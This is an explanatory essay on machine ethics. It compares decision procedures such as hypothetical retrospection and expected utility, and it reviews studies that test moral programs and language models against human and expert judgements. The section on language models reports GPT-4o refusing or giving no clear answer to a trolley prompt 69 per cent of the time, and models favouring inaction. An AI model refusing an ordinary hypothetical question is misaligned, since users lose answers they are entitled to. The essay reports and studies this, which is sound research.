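Even a program with enough computing power usually has to choose between actions with uncertain outcomes. The standard method is to maximise expected utility, as JEREMY does with its user's estimates of pleasure. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) implements an alternative devised by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. For each possible outcome, the program evaluates whether the choice would still be defensible in hindsight, given the information available at the time of the choice.

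In Hansson's example, someone can have an apple or toss a coin for a free holiday in Hawaii. A person who loses the toss can defend the choice, because they had a good chance of something far better than an apple. Taking the apple gives up that chance, so the procedure recommends the toss.

The program compares every possible outcome of one action with every possible outcome of the others. An outcome counts against its action if it passes two tests:

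1. Another action could have led to a better outcome.
2. The action behind the worse outcome did not have the higher expected utility.

For a moral rule, the tests are instead whether the outcome breaks the rule and whether the action made this more likely. The program selects an action with no outcomes that count against it. If there isn't one, it selects the action with the highest total probability of outcomes that remain defensible.

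Kolker and colleagues apply this to a university library system. A student starts revising the night before a test, and the system has data showing that everyone else on the course has borrowed the same book. If the system recommends it, there is a 0.6 chance that the student will use it. The student's chance of passing is 0.7 with the book and 0.3 without it. There is also a 0.05 chance that the other students will find out how the system used their data.

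If passing is worth 1 and nothing else counts, recommending the book has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54, and ignoring it has 0.3, so both methods favor recommending it. They still do if discovery by the other students counts as −1, which lowers the expected utility of recommending it to 0.49. If discovery counts as −5, that value falls to 0.29, and both methods favor ignoring the book.

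Apart from ties, hypothetical retrospection gives the same verdict as expected utility when all the values are on one scale and no rules apply. The action with the highest expected utility always passes the second test. Its best outcome must be better than the worst outcome of any other action, so every other action has at least one outcome for which both defences fail. Hypothetical retrospection adds an explanation in the form of an argument.

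The methods can differ once the designer adds a rule against misusing personal data. As before, only passing has value. Recommending the book always breaks the rule, so none of its outcomes is defensible. Ignoring the book is indefensible only if the student fails, which has a probability of 0.7, so ignoring it is preferred, with a 0.3 probability of a defensible outcome against 0 for recommending it. A program that maximises expected utility would need a numerical penalty for the breach, and would still recommend the book unless that penalty exceeded 0.54 − 0.3 = 0.24.

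Hansson's procedure spares the designer from putting a value on breaking the rule, but only by treating the rule as one that no benefit can outweigh. The system also lets designers rank one kind of good above any amount of another, such as holidays above apples. Kolker and colleagues admit that this can go wrong, because the program would give up a lifetime's supply of apples for a tiny chance of a holiday. Expected utility would avoid that mistake if someone could say roughly how many apples a holiday is worth.

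Neither method predicts the outcomes. The researchers supplied all ten by hand, eight for recommending the book and two for ignoring it. Each further yes-or-no uncertainty can double the number of outcomes, so the procedure also needs a way to choose which ones to examine. Hansson suggests looking for the most probable outcomes that would be hardest to defend.

### The argument that utilitarian machines are impossible

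A simple argument against utilitarian machines is based on the difficulty of prediction. Utilitarianism requires an agent to do whatever will have the best consequences. To find out what that is, a machine would have to compare every course of action open to it and trace the effects of each for as long as they last. On this argument, no machine can be a utilitarian because none can make that comparison.

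*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) uses the halting problem to argue that machines cannot make genuine moral judgements of any kind. It holds that a new moral decision must be consistent with the agent's existing commitments, and that the halting problem prevents a computer from dealing with the questions this raises.

In a made-up case, a computer controls a dam and will open the gates, flooding a village, if its program ever stops. A utilitarian deciding whether to evacuate the village would want to know whether the program will stop. This is the halting problem, and Turing proved that no algorithm can solve it for every program. But an algorithm can solve it for many programs, perhaps including this one. If the answer remains unknown, a machine can still weigh the downsides of evacuating against the risk of a flood.

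The simple argument is also too broad. People can't trace every consequence either, so it would imply that utilitarianism is impossible for them as well as for machines.

Utilitarians reply that a standard of rightness, which defines what makes an action right, need not be the procedure an agent uses to choose. Stenseke notes that Bentham, Mill and the later utilitarian Henry Sidgwick all offered their principle as a standard. A utilitarian driver can stop at a red light without calculating the consequences, because a habit of stopping does more good than calculating at each junction. On this view, a machine that can't find the best action may still be following the best available procedure.

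This seems a good answer to the claim that utilitarian machines are impossible, but it does not tell an engineer which procedure to build. By the utilitarian standard, the best procedure is the one that would lead to the best results over all the situations the machine will meet. Identifying that procedure exactly is a larger version of the problem it was supposed to avoid.

*Decision Procedures for Artificial Moral Agents* argues that the right decision procedure depends on an agent's capacities, so some machines should use different procedures from humans. In an emergency where a person should rely on habit, a robot that can simulate 30 actions in half a second may do better by calculating, but only if its simulator is accurate.

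An engineer can compare procedures by testing them, without a theory of all possible consequences. In the trial with two endangered robots, this would mean running both the existing engine and a version that sticks to its first choice, and counting the rescues. But a few dozen runs in an arena may not include the rare situation in which sticking to the first choice is disastrous.

Testing can show which of two procedures does better, but not whether the better one is good enough. Stenseke imagines a dilemma in which the best solution is worth 100 and the best approximation only 50. In the moderation example, the regret could be calculated because the network had only five people. When a situation is too complex to solve, the engineer doesn't know the best possible result and so can't tell how far short the machine falls.

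Simple rules still require forecasts, because somebody has to predict that following the rule will usually turn out well. People also have to set the limits of a machine that calculates consequences. Winfield and colleagues had their robot, A, look ten seconds ahead because that left time to simulate 30 actions. Another robot, H, could travel 0.7 metres in ten seconds, so A's engine registered no danger to H until H was within 0.7 metres of the hole. A could cover at most one metre in the same time, so from further away it might have set off too late.

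## Testing the verdicts against human judgement

An observer can see whether Winfield's robot kept someone out of the hole, but it is harder to check whether the robot was right to bump into her, because no instrument measures rightness. Dyoub and Lisi (2025) report in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* that most work on implementing machine ethics contains no evaluation or only an informal one. Researchers who do test a program's verdicts usually compare them with human judgements.

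Studies with human participants can test whether a program's verdicts match those of experts in ethics, whether they match the public's, and whether people accept a machine that decides by calculating utility. A program can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, since people may agree with a machine's choice and still distrust the machine.

### The ethical Turing test

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a test against experts. The GenEth system, the Andersons' successor to MedEthEx, learns the same kind of clauses from cases that ethicists have already decided. It starts without a fixed list of duties, and the ethicist names the morally relevant features as new cases come up. One of its domains is whether a car should take control from its driver. The car should leave control with a driver who swerves into a clear lane to avoid an object, but take over from one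 who is about to hit a person and hasn't braked.

Anderson and Anderson call their evaluation an ethical Turing test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by comparing its answers with a human's. Ethicists and the program respond to the same dilemmas, and the program passes if "a significant number" of its answers match theirs. The Andersons set no exact pass mark.

The test had 28 multiple-choice questions about reminding patients to take medication, responding to a patient who refuses treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists answered all of them, giving 140 answers. One was the ethicist on the project, and the paper doesn't name the other four.

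| Ethicist | Answers matching GenEth | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The project's own | 28 of 28 | 100% |
| Two outside ethicists, each | 25 of 28 | 89% |
| Another outside ethicist | 24 of 28 | 86% |
| Another outside ethicist | 21 of 28 | 75% |
| All five | 123 of 140 | 88% |

About 60 per cent of the questions were cases GenEth had trained on, and the project's ethicist had helped supply the right answers. Excluding that ethicist, the agreement rate is 95 out of 112, or 85 per cent.

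All the ethicists agreed with the program in 17 dilemmas, and a minority dissented in the other 11. The program therefore gave the majority's answer every time, and no other set of answers could have scored higher than 123. The missing 12 per cent is due to disagreement among the ethicists.

The 17 dissenting answers were spread over 11 dilemmas, with no more than two in each, so six dilemmas had two dissenters. The project's ethicist never dissented, so the four outside ethicists split evenly on all six. GenEth would have received the same score from them if it had answered those six the opposite way.

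Anderson and Anderson interpret the majorities as a consensus. They also hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree, a view they repeat in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (2015). A vote of three to two probably does not meet that standard when a member of the team casts the deciding vote. However, the most disputed domain was the refusal of treatment, which they consider less suitable for an autonomous machine than the other three.

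They expect agreement to improve if the questions point out the ethical features more clearly. But an ethicist who has been told which features matter can check only how the program weighs them. It is at least as important to check whether the program is considering the right features, and the clearer wording would make that harder.

### What the public would choose

MoralDM's builders tested it by comparing its choices with those of participants in published experiments, and the models fitted to Moral Machine answers predict the choices of the website's visitors. How well a utilitarian program would do on such a test depends on the dilemmas. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) asked roughly 2,000 people in the United Kingdom what someone should do in several dilemmas.

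| Type of dilemma | Example of the utilitarian option | Chose it | Rejected it | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm as a side effect | Redirect poisonous gas from six patients to one person | 70.3% | 18.4% | 11.3% |
| Harm as a means | Smother a crying baby so that soldiers don't find the people hiding | 42.3% | 45.7% | 12.0% |
| Helping strangers or those close by | Give to a malaria charity instead of a guide dog for a child at a son's school | 21.9% | 66.9% | 11.2% |

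A program that always took the utilitarian option would match about 70 per cent of answers to the first type of dilemma and 22 per cent of answers to the last.

### Blame for a robot's choice

People may also judge machines and humans by different standards. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle, Scheutz and two colleagues, 2016) investigated this with a trolley dilemma set in a coal mine. A train with four miners on board has lost its brakes and will hit a wall. Switching it to a side track would save them but kill a miner who is working there.

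In the first of three experiments, 633 people read the story online. The decision-maker was a repairman, a robot or a stationary AI system, and drawings showed the robot as either mechanical or humanlike. The readers learned whether the train had been switched, then rated the decision-maker's blame on a scale from none to the maximum possible.

The team had previously found that people blame a human more for switching the train and a robot more for leaving it on course. The new experiments reproduced this difference, but only for the mechanical-looking robot. The researchers report that the difference can also disappear if the story emphasizes the plight of the potential victims. So people seem to want a machine to make the utilitarian choice here, as long as it looks like a machine and the wording is neutral.

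Wächter and Lindner (2018), in *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots*, added everyday dilemmas. Thirty students sat one at a time opposite Immanuel, a talking robotic head. Its designers intend it to reason with HERA's causal agency models eventually, but in this study the experimenter controlled it from behind the student, using recorded speech. Immanuel described four dilemmas that its robot "colleagues" had faced and asked what each colleague should have done. It then revealed the colleague's decision, and the student rated the blame on an 11-point scale, reported below as 0 to 100.

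| Dilemma | Option labelled utilitarian | Median blame | Other option | Median blame | Students preferring each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | Lie to Mr Smith to make him exercise | 35 | Don't lie | 10 | 16 to 14 |
| Childcare | Let a child watch a film the parent has forbidden | 80 | Obey the parent | 0 | 2 to 28 |
| Shopping | Give €10 of excess change to an orphanage | 70 | Return it to the cashier, who would have to cover the loss | 0 | 3 to 27 |
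| Coal mine | Switch the train, saving four | 30 | Leave it on course | 50 | 24 to 6 |

Wächter and Lindner add up the medians and get 215 units of blame for the utilitarian robot, compared with 60 for a robot that follows familiar rules against lying, disobeying parents and causing harm. They conclude that rules or ranked values may suit companion robots better than utilitarian calculation.

The conclusion depends on two of the four dilemmas. Only the differences in the childcare and shopping cases were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and they account for 150 of the 215 units. The utilitarian label is also most doubtful in these two cases. In the childcare case, the researchers had the utilitarian robot choose the film because it would bring more happiness "in that situation", which leaves out the parent. In JEREMY, a parent very likely to be very unhappy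 would cancel out a child very likely to be very pleased. In the shopping case, the researchers acknowledge that a utilitarian might be indifferent, since the amount of money is the same either way, but they chose the donation because it benefits more people.

If the utilitarian robot had obeyed the parent and returned the money, its total would have been 65, almost the same as the rule-following robot's. The study is therefore better evidence that people blame robots for breaking promises and agreements than that people blame robots for calculating. The students' explanations support this reading. In the childcare case, they mentioned instructions, the parent's rights and age ratings, but never the child's happiness.

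The coal mine result doesn't quite match the earlier experiments either. Immanuel has a humanlike face, so one would expect more blame for switching the train. The students gave slightly less, though with about 15 people judging each option, the difference could easily be due to chance.

People's preference for utilitarian robots may also be narrower than the trolley cases suggest. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments with 3,752 participants in which a robot had to rescue someone and could only choose whom. Participants judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent accident victim than for rescuing two people who had caused the accident, although a program that counted only lives would save the two.

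### Trust in a utilitarian adviser

People may reject a machine that only gives advice, even though it leaves the decision to a person. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray found across nine studies that people did not want machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine or war, partly because machines lack a complete mind.

Myers and Everett tested how people judge moral advisers in four studies with 2,604 participants in total. In the first, 1,008 people each read two dilemmas, one with harm as a side effect and one with harm as a means. Half saw advice from human experts, and half saw the same advice from AI systems. One adviser gave a utilitarian recommendation, and the other refused to sacrifice anyone. Participants then rated each adviser's trustworthiness from 1 to 7. The second study, with 1,030 people, replaced the side-effect dilemmas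 with choices between helping strangers and helping people close by.

The researchers report effects as standardised coefficients, and planned their samples on the basis that 0.3 is small to medium.

| Effect on trust | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Human adviser rather than AI | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Advice against the utilitarian option | Depended on the dilemma | 0.42 |
| The same, in dilemmas with harm as a means, allowing for agreement with the advice | 0.09 | 0.11 |

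In the first study, people trusted utilitarian advisers less when the harm was a means and more when it was a side effect. Much of this was because people trusted advisers who recommended what they would have chosen themselves. This agreement affected trust much more than whether the advice was utilitarian. In the choices between strangers and people close by, controlling for agreement removed the loss of trust in utilitarian advisers. When the harm was a means, a small loss of trust remained, and in the second study it was larger for human advisers than for AI. Participants expected AI to be utilitarian, so they may have drawn fewer conclusions about its character from its advice.

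The last study most clearly distinguishes trusting an adviser from agreeing with it. In its scenario, a gunman tells an office worker to kill one random colleague, or a bomb will kill the other five. In one variation the worker is a woman instead of a man, and in another there are about 1,000 people to save. The 377 participants compared four advisers. One always recommended the killing, one always opposed it, one changed its advice only when there were 1,000 lives at stake, and one changed it only when the worker was a woman.

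Participants most trusted the adviser who always opposed the killing, and least trusted the one influenced by the worker's sex. They trusted the adviser who responded to the 1,000 lives less than the one who never changed, though they agreed with both about equally. A designer who wanted people's trust would therefore have some reason to make the program ignore numbers that its users consider important. Nearly half of participants (48.5 per cent) thought the consistent utilitarian was the adviser most likely to be an AI.

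Some evidence points the other way. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, participants in another study attributed more moral agency to a competent-sounding chatbot when the stakes were high, particularly if it gave utilitarian advice. But people can regard a chatbot as a moral agent without trusting it.

### Language models and the trolley

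Hundreds of millions of people can already ask a language model for advice. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-mini, a reasoning model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. They used the trolley problem and its footbridge version, in which saving five people means pushing someone to his death. The reasoning model gave "decisively more utilitarian" answers, and they asked whether greater logical ability makes models more receptive to utilitarian reasoning.

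They named each dilemma in the prompt without describing it, asked "Should I pull the lever?" or its equivalent, and required a yes or no and the number of deaths. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Johannes Himmelreich repeated the study and then changed the wording. In one new version he described the scene in full, and in another he asked whether the act was morally permissible instead of what the user should do. OpenAI had retired o1-mini by then, so he used two later reasoning models, o3-mini and o3. The table gives the percentage of utilitarian answers in 100 attempts at each wording.

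| Model | Trolley: original | Trolley: described | Trolley: "permissible" | Footbridge: original | Footbridge: described | Footbridge: "permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 100 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86 | 94 | 97 | 5 | 43 | 9 |

In the trolley case, the effect attributed to reasoning comes from the wording of the prompt. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, refused or gave no clear answer to the original wording 69 per cent of the time, but chose the utilitarian option every time when the prompt described the scene. GPT-4o-mini, which also isn't a reasoning model, chose that option every time under both wordings.

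The footbridge results give Pfeffer and colleagues more support. When the prompt described the scene, only the reasoning models ever recommended pushing the man. But GPT-4o-mini had the highest figure for any footbridge prompt, 92 per cent. It usually called the push permissible but almost never advised it, a position a person could coherently hold. It also answered "yes" to a version of the trolley prompt in which yes and no had swapped meanings, so its perfect trolley score may have little to do with the five lives.

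All four are older models, and other tests of models from the same few years gave conflicting results. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim called GPT-4 "outright utilitarian" and found that instructing it to decide by duties instead had essentially no effect. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Llama favoured inaction and tended to answer "no".

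Larger tests help to explain the conflict. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models 302 dilemmas in which one option, such as killing a gang leader to free hostages, broke a moral rule. They asked each question 60 times, varying the format and the order of the options. Nineteen of the models usually kept the rule. The researchers then spelled out the benefits of breaking it, described the victims' suffering vividly, or made the victims relatives of the decision-maker. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points.

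People also respond to these changes, so such shifts aren't necessarily mistakes. In a survey of 132 people, the family version moved judgements by 12.2 points, the emotional version by 10.5 and the version that stressed benefits by 8.3. Most models responded more strongly to benefits than to any other change. A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift as they did. GPT-4o-mini matched the survey in 65 per cent of the original dilemmas, while OpenHermes, a small open model, matched it in only 35 per cent. But OpenHermes followed people's reactions to benefits and suffering more closely.

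Telling a model which theory to use doesn't ensure consistency either. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked three small open models several versions of the same moral question under a single theory, then translated the answers into formal logic to look for contradictions. The share of contradictory pairs ranged from almost none to 78 per cent, depending on the theory and the scenario. Larger models may be more consistent.

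Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, are more optimistic. They looked at reasons instead of verdicts, asking models to list what a good analysis of a dilemma should consider. The lists from three leading models covered 84 to 89 per cent of the points that professional philosophers had listed. But four much smaller models scored 81 to 86 per cent, which suggests that the test is easy or rewards long lists. A calculating program also has to weigh these considerations, and the tests of stability suggest that the weighing depends heavily on how the question is asked.

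### "It agrees with people, so its calculus is valid"

Suppose a calculating program did match human judgements in a well-run test. The argument that its method is therefore valid has four premises:

1. The program's verdicts match people's verdicts on the test cases.
2. The test cases are a fair sample of the cases the program will face.
3. People's verdicts on these cases are right.
4. A program that reaches the right verdicts must be calculating in the right way.

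Matching people's judgements usually means matching the majority's, and the majority may be small. The students preferred the lie to Mr Smith by 16 to 14, so a robot that lied would have matched them, but two students changing their minds would have reversed the majority. A robot that followed the majority in all four of Wächter and Lindner's dilemmas would have a perfect score for agreeing with majorities, yet it would have gone against 25 of the 120 individual preferences. It is also unclear which judgements a machine should match, since people may want a robot to switch the train but a repairman to leave it alone.

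The sample of cases is rarely fair. In MoralDM's first test, participants had always chosen the option with the lower utility, and most of GenEth's test questions were training cases. Trolley problems are unlike the decisions almost any real machine would face, because they state every outcome with certainty and the machine doesn't have to predict any. A care robot is much more likely to face a disobedient child than a runaway train, and Wächter and Lindner's students judged those two cases very differently.

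Even a large majority in a fair sample could be wrong. Two-thirds of Myers and Everett's participants favoured helping people close by over doing more good for strangers. A utilitarian would say they were mistaken and a program that agreed with them had copied the mistake. Ethicists may be a better standard because they have considered more objections, but the outside ethicists in GenEth's test split evenly on six of the 28 questions. Blame and trust are even weaker evidence. People trusted a consistent adviser more than an inconsistent one they agreed with just as often, so their trust depended on something besides whether the advice was right.

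We also can't tell from a right verdict which method produced it. In HERA, both the utilitarian principle and double effect permit switching the trolley, so agreement about the switch can't show which principle is correct. When the prompt described the scenes, GPT-4o always recommended the switch and never the push. HERA's developers get the same pair of verdicts from double effect, but someone who had seen only the switch answers would have called GPT-4o utilitarian.

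The difference matters when circumstances change. JEREMY and a loyal friend might agree about every hospital visit until the user has promised to visit on an evening when the concert would give slightly more pleasure. JEREMY cannot take the promise into account, and a test without promises would not reveal this. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) goes beyond verdicts by sorting models' explanations by the moral theory they resemble, but an explanation may not describe the process that produced the answer.

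In a small enough domain, the method may hardly matter. MedEthEx distinguishes only 18 cases, so a panel of ethicists could check every verdict, and a patient would be no worse off if the clauses behind the verdicts were philosophically mistaken. Such a check would justify using the program for those cases, but not the principle itself, which the argument is meant to justify.

### Agreement as evidence: reflective equilibrium

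Agreement with people can still count as evidence, and the best account of how is Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which people revise principles and judgements in light of each other. MedEthEx's designers said they were following this method. It starts from considered judgements, which people make calmly, with the relevant facts and no personal stake. When a principle conflicts with one of these judgements, people revise whichever is less secure.

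Philosophers call this the narrow version. The wide version also includes general arguments and background theories, such as Hare's view that intuitions are reliable in everyday cases but not in bizarre ones. It can therefore give a reason to disregard even a popular judgement.

The main argument for the method is that moral reasoning has nowhere else to start. A utilitarian who rejects intuitions still relies on the judgement that everyone's pleasure matters equally, which they accept because it seems right on reflection. Someone who refused to count any such judgement as evidence would have no reason to accept that one. A critic can reply that prejudices may be consistent with one another and still be prejudices. The wide version of the method reduces this danger by exposing judgements to more kinds of challenge, but can't eliminate it.

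On this view, the strength of the evidence depends on how likely the agreement would have been if the calculus were unsound. Suppose a sound calculus would match a considered judgement 80 per cent of the time and an unsound one 50 per cent. Each match then multiplies the odds that the calculus is sound by 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, and ten independent matches would multiply them by about 110. But if all ten judgements came from people repeating the same textbook, they would provide little more evidence than a single match. A match also can't help decide between two rival theories that give the same verdict, as they do in the trolley switch case. The footbridge case is a better test because their verdicts differ.

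GenEth implements part of this method. If two cases have the same features to the same degree but opposite verdicts, the program reports a contradiction. If both verdicts are right, the ethicist must find a feature that distinguishes the cases or measure an existing one more finely. For example, adding a case about a bale of hay in the road led the team to widen the scales for harm and for collisions. The ethicist can also edit or delete a case, so judgements can be revised as well as principles.

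The ethical Turing test leaves out this exchange because it only counts matching answers. A test closer to reflective equilibrium would show each dissenting ethicist the clause behind GenEth's verdict and the cases that support it, then ask again. If the ethicist switched to GenEth's answer for a good reason, that would support the principle. If the ethicist still disagreed and could explain why, the program would have a new case to learn from.

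It would matter why an ethicist changed their mind to agree with GenEth, because they might have deferred to the program without finding a better reason. Myers and Everett describe an earlier experiment in which people's views of the footbridge case depended on ChatGPT's advice, whether or not they knew it came from a machine. Nokhiz and colleagues add that users underestimate this influence. One way to check whether the ethicist had deferred would be to give them a new case to which the same reason applies, without revealing the program's verdict.
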